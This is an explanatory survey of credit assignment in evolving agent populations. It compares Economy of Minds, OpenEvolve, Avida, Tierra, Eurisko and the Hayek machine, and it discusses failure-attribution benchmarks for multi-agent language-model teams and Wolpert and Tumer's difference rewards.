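OpenEvolve, the competing system on the routing task, assigns no credit to individual parts of a program. Asankhaya Sharma released it in 2025 as an open-source counterpart to AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary coding agent. A language model rewrites a program, an evaluator scores the new version as a whole, and high-scoring versions become starting points for further changes. As in Avida, a useful edit survives because it belongs to a program that does well.

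The routing task, called Cloudcast, asks for a program that sends data from one cloud region to several others. A simulator totals the transfer charges across five scenarios. The starting program's total is about 1,035. OpenEvolve reduced this to 930 in 300 iterations, and Economy of Minds reached an average of 673 in 30 episodes. A team of agents that made 30 attempts without evolving got no lower than 999. All three methods used the same model, GPT-5-mini.

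Qi and colleagues list the steps of ten episodes, which contain 107 actions and about 20 evaluations of the program. At that rate, a full run of thirty episodes would take roughly 320 actions and 60 evaluations. The model also has to decide at each step, for every living agent, whether that agent should wake up. Economy of Minds thus probably needed far fewer evaluations than OpenEvolve, but not fewer calls to the model. OpenEvolve still took longer to run.

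The result is good evidence that Economy of Minds can improve this program, but it doesn't isolate the effect of credit assignment. Its agents could inspect files, edit code, check whether it ran and try again before submitting anything. A fairer test would give one agent the same tools and number of calls, and select only on the cost of its finished program.

Cloudcast also suits whole-program scoring unusually well, because a simulator can compare two programs directly. When success varies by chance, the comparison takes many tasks. Telling a 55% success rate from a 50% one takes about 800 independent tasks per system, if the difference is to be twice its standard error. Payments between agents don't remove this noise, but one task can change the wealth of several agents at once.

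The payments may also have rewarded agents for work done in earlier episodes. Each Cloudcast episode starts from the program the previous episode produced. According to Qi and colleagues' project page, the reward depends on how much cheaper the program is than the original. Episode 27 reduced the cost by 36.5%, and episode 28 ended with the same score. If the page describes the payment exactly, the agents in episode 28 earned the same reward without improving the program. The chip-design test avoided this by rewarding only designs that broke the record.

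### Finding the agent that caused a failure

Exploration works well only if the language model can tell what a failed agent did wrong, but in the example above the agent that went broke wasn't the one at fault. Researchers have separately tested how well language models can trace failures to their causes.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 teams of language-model agents. Three experts spent 84 hours in total identifying the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

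GPT-4o then tried to find the same agents and steps. At best, it identified the agent in 53.5% of cases and the step in 14.2%. It found the agent most often when it read the whole log at once, but was usually better at finding the step when it read the log one step at a time. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, it almost never found the right step.

Newer models do much better. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested Claude Opus 5 on the same failures. In their own method, a model first draws a graph that links each step to earlier work it reused. A model then follows the links back from the failure and checks each one against the log. The table combines their results with those of Zhang and colleagues, for cases where the model didn't know the right answer to the task:

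| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, longer logs | Step, longer logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, whole log | 67.2% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, graph | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

The short logs have at most ten steps and come from teams that an algorithm assembled. The longer ones come from a single team designed by hand. Even the best method misses the decisive step in more than two thirds of the longer logs.

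Some of the difficulty arises because these logs record what each agent wrote but not what it had read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded both for 220 failures and gave the model the correct answer to each task. The model identified the agent responsible for the failure in 65.9% of cases and the step in 30.3%, compared with about 54% and 17% when it saw neither the agents' inputs nor the description of the system. Letting it also rerun the team from a suspected step provided evidence that a log can't, but raised its accuracy in finding the right step only to 33.3%.

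The two research groups also assign blame differently. Suppose a researcher agent invents a fact and a verifier agent fails to notice. If correcting the invented fact would have saved the run, Zhang and colleagues blame the researcher agent, whose mistake came first. Chen and colleagues blame the verifier, because the team could still have recovered until the verifier missed the error. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that experts can reasonably disagree about such cases and allows for several views of the same failure.

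A program can also score highly by guessing where mistakes usually occur. If 40% of the labelled mistakes were at step 1, a program that always answered "step 1" would score 40% without reading anything. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore reports how much a method improves on guessing from position alone.

A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids much of the argument over labels because its builders create the failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), they insert an error into a successful run and keep the result only if the run then fails. They did this 12,326 times. The inserted error was therefore enough to cause the failure, although inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) calls the task nearly solved for single-agent runs and tests its own method only on multi-agent runs.

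An agent can make the decisive mistake in one task and still raise the team's average, in which case removing it would make the team worse. Selection requires an estimate of that average, and GPT-4o did better on totals than on single cases. On the longer logs, all three methods that used GPT-4o correctly named the agent that caused the most failures. But that agent may have caused the most failures because it acted most often, so the totals alone are a poor reason to replace it.

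### How much evolution did

Economy of Minds produced behaviour that depended on several agents and changed with the task. In one scientific problem, five kinds of agent took ten turns, repeatedly checking and correcting the calculation, although nobody had set the order. This behaviour meets the weak standard for complex behaviour. But the designers had already written the roles of planner, executor and verifier, and the language model could follow such instructions before the first auction.

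In mathematics, training raised the Llama population's score from 15.9% to a mean of 43.9%. But the same model scores 51.9% when it works alone, without the limits to short outputs and narrow roles, so the economy mostly recovered ability that those limits had taken away. In chip design, the population repeatedly arrived at an efficient way of arranging the calculation that was not in its instructions. But engineers already knew this arrangement, so the language model may well have learned about it in training.

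There were also few new agents. Qi and colleagues list eight changed prompts for one Cloudcast run. One change came after the agent that requests evaluations had wasted several on code that didn't improve the score, and the new prompt told it to run quick checks first. Avida populations, by comparison, tried millions of different programs. Eight changes can be enough because the language model reads about a failure and proposes a sensible remedy, which is already a form of credit assignment.

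In the scientific task, descendants of one executor were responsible for nine of the eleven successes. Over five generations, the executor's prompt grew from four general instructions to eight specific checks, such as whether there are enough equations to find all the unknowns. Qi and colleagues suggest that these checks reduced the need for separate verifiers and so allowed shorter sequences of agents. The evidence for this is mixed, since the first success they list took only three turns and one of the last took ten.

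These results leave open whether language-model agents can evolve complex behaviour when credit is badly wrong. The model can't acquire lasting new skills during a run, a limit that *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) finds across economies of this kind. An agent can therefore perform well because of skills the model already had, even if the population learned very little from the payments.

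A useful control would keep the language model, the roles and the number of rewrites the same, but choose at random which agents to copy, amend or remove. If that population improved as much, the payments would have contributed little to the improvement. A second control could let agents create money, as in Baum and Durdanovic's runs, and test whether agents written by a language model also stop cooperating.

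## What the six systems share and where they differ

Economy of Minds and the Hayek machine both pay agents through auctions, while Tierra's programs gain only the chance to copy themselves. The first table compares how agents gain in the six systems.

| System | What selection keeps or discards | Source of reward | Can agents create reward from nothing? | Who can claim it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
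| Classifier systems | Single rules | The task, and the rules that act next | No, payments only move it | In Holland's version, every rule active when the task pays |
| Eurisko | Heuristics | Other heuristics, and Lenat | Yes | Any heuristic that edits the records |
| Tierra | Self-copying programs | Processor time and memory | No | Any program that gets a processor to copy it |
| Avida | Self-copying programs | Faster processing for correct results | No, Avida checks each result | The program that writes the result |
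| Hayek machine | Programs with money | The task, and the next buyer | No | The owner of the world |
| Economy of Minds | Prompts with money | The task, and the next buyer | No, though newcomers' money apparently comes from outside | The agent that acted last |

The second table compares what evolved.

| System | Exploit observed | Complex behaviour | Success on an outside task |
|---|---|---|---|
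| Classifier systems | A rule that profited by leading to failure | Default rules with exceptions | Controlled a simulated pipeline, but did poorly on long chains |
| Eurisko | H59 took credit for others' conjectures | Fleets built from many design rules | Two tournament wins, with Lenat's help |
| Tierra | Parasites, hyper-parasites and cheaters | Programs that needed one another to copy themselves | No task |
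| Avida | Programs that behaved differently when tested | EQU built from simpler operations | EQU in 23 of 50 populations |
| Hayek machine | Agents created money when the rules allowed it | Chains of hundreds of agents | 100-block stacks, half a Rubik's cube |
| Economy of Minds | None reported | Agents that took turns in an order nobody set | Beat most comparisons, often on few questions |

### How selection works without accurate credit

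In every system, an agent's survival depends on what it gains. A simple model makes this precise. Let $n_i$ be the number of agents of type $i$ in a population $S$, $g_i(S)$ their average gain and $\bar g(S)$ the average gain of all agents. If gains are positive, the next generation contains

$$n_i \leftarrow n_i \, \frac{g_i(S)}{\bar g(S)}$$

agents of that type. A type spreads when it gains more than the average. The outside payment $V(S)$ doesn't appear in the formula, so selection works in the same way whether or not an agent's gain has anything to do with its contribution. Credit assignment is the link between $g_i$ and $V$, and someone has to build it into the rules.

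The gain also depends on $S$, which changes as some types spread and others disappear, as in Tierra's arms race. In the Hayek machine, an agent that stacks blocks is worth much more once other agents remove the wrong blocks first. Each new type changes which other types can do well, so behaviour that depends on many agents can build up.

Complex behaviour arose both in Tierra and in the Hayek machine, where credit assignment was probably close to accurate. Interaction between agents therefore explains the complexity better than inaccurate credit assignment does. But interaction doesn't guarantee complexity, because the Hayek machine's agents stopped cooperating once they could create money.

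### Misdirected credit, no task and no credit for parts

Baum and Durdanovic's claim covers systems with and without an outside task. In classifier systems and Eurisko, people wanted a result, and some of the reward for it went to agents that hadn't helped. An experimenter can measure the harm by removing such an agent. Tierra had no outside task, so there was no correct reward to compare with the actual one.

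In most Avida experiments, the right program got the reward, but its parts got no separate credit. This slowed selection without misdirecting it. The evolution of EQU is therefore less surprising than the evolution of complexity when harmful agents collect the rewards.

Better credit assignment would affect these systems differently. In a classifier system, it could stop selection from keeping harmful rules. In Avida, it could reduce the number of programs that evolution has to try. In Tierra, it would have no effect unless someone first set a goal for the population.

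### When an agent's gain follows the system's

In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, two researchers at NASA, directly address the design problem of what rewards to give many learning programs so that the whole system does well when each pursues its own reward.

They published a precise condition with a colleague. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, call a system "factored" if, for every agent $i$,

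$$g_i(z') \ge g_i(z) \iff G(z') \ge G(z)$$

whenever $z$ and $z'$ start out differing only in the state of agent $i$. Here $G$ is the result for the whole system. In plainer terms, the agent's reward is aligned with the system's: a change to one agent raises its reward only if it doesn't lower the overall result.

A weaker condition requires only that the system does better whenever all the agents do better at once. Equal shares meet it because they add up to the total. But it allows one agent to gain while the others lose more, which is how agent B prospered in the shared-reward example.

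One way to align rewards is to pay every agent the whole result. Another is the difference reward, which pays each agent the system's result with it minus the result without it:

$$D_i = V(S) - V(S \text{ without } i)$$

Agent $i$ cannot change the second term, as long as that term describes a system without it, so any change in its behaviour alters $D_i$ by exactly as much as it alters $V$. Wolpert and his colleagues call $D_i$ the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film, because it compares the world with one in which the agent never existed.

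In the shared-reward example, agent A earned 90 alone and the pair earned 60 when B interfered. The three rules pay B as follows:

| Rule | B interferes | B stays out of the way |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share among active agents | +30 | 0 |
| Whole result to everyone | +60 | +90 |
| Difference reward | -30 | 0 |

With equal shares, B does best by interfering. The other two rules reward B for staying out of the way, but if every agent receives the whole result, an idle B scores as much as A. That may be acceptable if the agents learn and are not replaced. Selection, however, can't favour one team member over another if they all have the same score. The difference reward gives A 60 when B interferes and 90 when B doesn't, assuming B can't solve the task alone, so selection can distinguish A from B.

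### A bar that gets too crowded

Wolpert and colleagues tested the three rules on a version of the El Farol bar problem, a puzzle by the economist Brian Arthur. Each week, 168 agents each pick one of seven nights to visit a bar. They learn only from the rewards they received on earlier visits. If $x$ agents come on the same night, their total enjoyment is

$$x \, e^{-x/6}$$

This is highest when six agents come, at about 2.2. With 168 agents and seven nights, there are four times too many visitors to give every night its ideal crowd. After 2,000 weeks, typical results were:

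| What each agent received | Total enjoyment per week |
|---|---|
| An equal share of its night's enjoyment | 3.25 |
| The total enjoyment of all seven nights | 6.01 |
| Its difference reward | 13.05 |

Under equal shares, an agent on a night with $x$ visitors receives $e^{-x/6}$, so it always gains by moving to a less crowded night. The agents spread out until every night has about 24 visitors and is worth only 0.44.

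With difference rewards, six agents came on each of six nights and the other 132 all came on the seventh. They stayed there because a seventh visitor to a six-person night would lower that night's total enjoyment by about 0.03 and so receive a negative reward. One more visitor on the crowded night makes almost no difference, since there is almost no enjoyment left to lose. The best total therefore requires most of the agents to have a bad evening. Aligning the agents' rewards with $G$ leads them to increase $G$ even when the result is unfair to them.

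Giving every agent the total as its reward also led to the best arrangement, but it took about 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as difference rewards. This is because each agent's reward depended on what the other 167 did that week, which hid the effect of its own choice. Wolpert and Tumer (1999) point out in *A Survey of Collective Intelligence* that this problem gets worse as the number of agents grows. The difference reward removes most of this noise by subtracting most of the other agents' effect on the total.

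These agents learned, and the experimenters didn't breed or replace them. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which rewards encourage useful behaviour, but only indirect evidence about how a population would evolve under those rewards.

### The cost of leaving an agent out

The difference reward is easy to calculate in the bar problem because removing an agent only lowers one night's attendance by one. More generally, Wolpert and his colleagues take the record of what happened, set one agent's part of it to zero and recalculate the result, without simulating how the other agents would have reacted.

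This shortcut saves a lot of computing, but it works only for some tasks. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer's *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* guarantees alignment only if the removed agent or group does not affect what the others do later. Chains of agents break that condition. If we delete the moves of a Hayek agent that cleared away the wrong blocks, the record still shows later agents stacking blocks they could not have reached without those moves. Deleting everything the agent influenced would keep the rewards aligned, but the first agent in a chain influences almost everything that follows, so its reward would be nearly as noisy as the total.

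The alternative is to rerun the task without the agent. Zhang notes that this requires either repeating the task itself or having a model that predicts the outcome. If a team of language-model agents exchanges 100 messages, removing each message in turn and regenerating the ones after it takes 4,950 more messages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) identifies this growing amount of computation as the limitation of C3, a method that estimates credit for each message.

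Researchers have reduced the work of assigning credit by assigning it in less detail. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) removes one agent's whole contribution and asks how the joint result would change. The method was designed for a chain of two agents, according to *The Trace Is the State* (2026), so only one other agent has to answer again. That paper also points out that if a language-model team's recorded text contains everything that affects what happens next, a program can restart the team from any message to find out what would have followed. Physical robots can't be restarted this way because some of their actions, such as dropping a glass, can't be undone.

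Even with reruns, chance can hide an agent's effect. Agent B lowers the success rate from 90% to 60%, but one run with B and one without have the same outcome 58% of the time. Another 6% of the time, only the run with B succeeds, so B looks helpful. It takes about 15 pairs of runs before the average difference is twice its standard error. For an agent that lowers the success rate from 90% to 89%, it takes about 7,500 pairs.

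*Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) adapts an older remedy to language-model agents. It keeps the random events after the choice the same in both runs, so any difference between the runs comes from the choice. About 400 pairs of runs are then enough if our slightly harmful agent only ever turns successes into failures. The method needs tools that give the same answer every time, or stored copies of their answers.

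Evolving a team can approximate each agent's contribution with less computation than rerunning the task without that agent. *Balancing Selection Pressures, Multiple Objectives, and Neural Modularity* (2017) keeps a separate population for each place in the team and tests every candidate with several randomly chosen sets of teammates. In the shared-reward example, B would average 60 with teammates like A, while a rival for B's place that did nothing would average 90. A candidate can still do well by luck if it gets good teammates.

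Duplicate agents cause the same problem as redundant code did in Avida's knockout tests. If an agent has an identical copy, both have a difference reward of zero. If running an agent lowers its balance, a system that deletes every agent with a negative balance will delete both and lose the ability they provided. To keep it, the system has to delete one and then recalculate the other's reward.

### What each remedy assumes

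The systems and methods so far suggest four ways to stop harmful agents from prospering. They work under different conditions:

| Remedy | What it needs | Where it has trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership, with conserved money | Separate property, and buyers that can judge what it is worth | Several agents acting on the same thing at once |
| Selection for accurate prediction, as in XCS | Situations that recur, with payoffs far enough apart | Long chains with small differences in payoff |
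| Difference rewards | A measure of the overall result, and a way to calculate it without the agent | Costly reruns, chance and duplicate agents |
| Scoring the whole | Many complete systems to compare | Useful parts inside bad systems |

Ownership and difference rewards are more similar than they look. In the Hayek machine, a newcomer has to outbid the best current agent, whose bid is roughly what the system would earn without the newcomer. It then receives what the system earns with it. Its profit is therefore close to

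$$V(S) - V(S \text{ without } i)$$

which is its difference reward. In the worked auction, B paid 91 for control and earned 60, a loss of 31. Its difference reward is -30, and the remaining 1 is the amount by which it outbid A. The auction therefore gets an estimate of the missing term from the other agents' bids, without running the task again. The estimate is only as good as the bids, though.

Difference rewards don't always add up to what the task pays. If a task pays 100 and needs both of two agents, each has a difference reward of 100, so the total is 200. In the shared-reward example, the task paid 60, but the difference rewards of A and B add up to 30. A designer can hand out such rewards as scores, but agents that pay one another from a fixed supply of money can't always match them.

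Wolpert and Tumer argue that a designer who controls the agents' rewards doesn't need auctions to get honest bids. This holds when one laboratory builds and runs the population. Payments are more useful when the agents belong to different people, because nobody can just assign them new goals. Wolpert and Tumer also warn that money doesn't suit every goal, since a payment scheme that produces a high value of $G$ produces a low value of $-G$.

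XCS doesn't have to decide which rules deserve a reward, because it selects rules by how accurately they predict reward. Scoring the system only as a whole requires the least from the designer, but probably takes the most trials when the system has many parts.

### Ecosystems and markets

Miller and Drexler explain the difference between helpful and harmful competition by comparing biological ecosystems with idealised markets, in which nobody can steal:

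| | Ecosystem | Idealised market |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Population, biomass and energy | Net worth |
| What transfers conserve | Matter and energy | Currency and goods |
| How to get what another has | By force or by exchange | Only with the owner's consent |
| Source of variation | Small, mostly random mutations | Planned changes as well |
| Typical stable strategy | "Teeth and armor" | "Productive and wary" |

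Antelopes gain nothing from being eaten, so they evolve ways to escape, and their predators evolve ways to catch them. Both spend energy on the contest. A seller, by contrast, wants buyers to find it, since both expect to gain from a sale. Sellers still compete, but by offering buyers something better. Fraud is still possible, so buyers that check what they are getting do better.

Comparing the systems helps to separate two rules that the Hayek machine combines, conservation and consent. Ecosystems have conservation, since a lion can't create meat from nothing, but they have no general rule of consent. Eurisko had neither rule. Conserving Worth would have stopped H59 from raising its own score without lowering another heuristic's, but it wouldn't have stopped one heuristic from taking another's Worth. Tierra limited memory and processor time, but a hyper-parasite could still capture another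 program's processor.

Miller and Drexler admit that markets have problems too, including fraud, monopolies, business cycles and public goods, which benefit agents that haven't paid for them. They also argue that predation matters more than cooperation in nature, citing the fact that ecology textbooks contain diagrams of who eats whom but none of who helps whom. This evidence is weak, because the diagrams may partly reflect which relationships ecologists had found easiest to study by 1988.

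Nature also contains a good deal of cooperation without courts or currency. Phelps and Russell (2015), in *Economic drivers of biological complexity*, collect examples:

- **Black hamlets**, fish that produce both eggs and sperm, mate in pairs and take turns to provide a few eggs for the partner to fertilise. If one fish stops providing eggs, the other has lost only a few.
- **Female baboons** groom mothers in return for time with their infants. They groom for longer when there are fewer infants in the group.
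- **Fruit trees** pay animals in sugar to carry their seeds. An animal that stayed by the tree to avoid carrying the seeds would be easy prey.
- **Plants and fungi** exchange carbon and phosphorus. Models of this trade predict that both can grow faster by specialising, even if the plant is better at obtaining both.

Biologists have also worked out when cooperation can evolve. Animals may help relatives because relatives share many of their genes. Unrelated animals can help each other if they meet often enough. In a rule from Martin Nowak that Phelps and Russell quote, cooperation through repeated favours can evolve when

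$$w > \frac{c}{b}$$

where $w$ is the chance that the same two animals meet again, $c$ is the cost of a favour and $b$ is its benefit. A favour that costs 1 and brings the other animal 3 requires a chance of more than one in three.

Most of the four examples resemble trade, so they support part of Miller and Drexler's case. They show that exchange can evolve without anyone designing rules to protect it. Some animals enforce a kind of property by defending a territory. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, are a better example of cooperation without a market. They descend from separate organisms but now reproduce inside cells, so their success depends on the cell's. Like the instructions in an Avida program, they don't need a separate reward for each contribution.

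Phelps and Russell attribute much of life's complexity to cooperation in which small units combine into larger ones. Arms races such as Tierra's are therefore only one route to complexity, and perhaps not the main one in biology.

The same two species can also help each other at one time and harm each other at another. Phelps and Russell give the example of grass, which grows best when animals graze on it moderately, but suffers when there are none and is destroyed when there are too many. An agent's difference reward can likewise change from positive to negative as its numbers grow, so a system can't rely on labelling an agent a parasite just once.

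### Whether strict credit removes stepping stones

An agent that is useless now may be necessary for something valuable later, so a system that credits agents only for their current contribution could remove it too soon. This is the main reason to think inaccurate credit might sometimes help evolution.

Suppose agents X and Y together can solve a task that pays 100 units of money a round, but neither achieves anything alone. X appears first. Its difference reward is zero, it has 10 units, and running it costs 0.1 a round, so it runs out of money after 100 rounds. If Y has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in any round, there is only about a 10% chance that it appears before then. Under a looser rule for assigning credit, X could collect 0.1 a round from rewards that other agents earned, and survive until Y appeared. Waiting would cost the others about 100 units on average, which X and Y could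 earn back in one round.

But the looser rule would also keep agents that never find a partner. If only one bystander in 10,000 turns out to be like X, and each survives as long as X, the bystanders take a million units from the others for each success. X and Y would need 10,000 rounds to make up that loss. So the strength of the objection depends on how common useful stepping stones are, which was not measured in any of the six systems.

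Avida partly supports this idea, because EQU never evolved without rewards for simpler operations and sometimes depended on a harmful mutation. But programs in those experiments already earned their rewards almost entirely through their own work, so a mutant can survive for a time at a disadvantage even when credit is accurate. The Hayek machine's runs with free money are also evidence against loosening the rules carelessly.

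Miller and Drexler suggest investors as a way to keep promising agents without rewarding all the others. In biology, a lineage that gets worse for a while usually loses to competitors before it can reach something better. An investor can fund an agent through a period of losses if it has reason to expect success. Good investors earn money and can invest more, while bad ones go broke. People and other agents that can plan may also make several changes at once and avoid the bad intermediate stage.

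Baum and Durdanovic adopted only part of this idea. Creators in the Hayek machine invest in their offspring, but the rule for removing agents doesn't let a new agent lose money at first and recover later. Qi and colleagues remove an agent only when its money falls below zero, which gives new agents more time to recover. Their language model can also rewrite a whole prompt in one step. They don't test whether either feature preserves stepping stones.

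Part of the disagreement is about timing. Wolpert and Tumer define $G$ over a system's entire history, so X would receive credit if Y eventually arrived. Credit that is accurate over the long run can therefore look undeserved in the meantime. But X needs money before anyone knows whether Y will arrive, so an investor can only guess. The Hayek machine's metalearning runs, which paid creators a share of what their creations later earned, came closest to testing such guesses.
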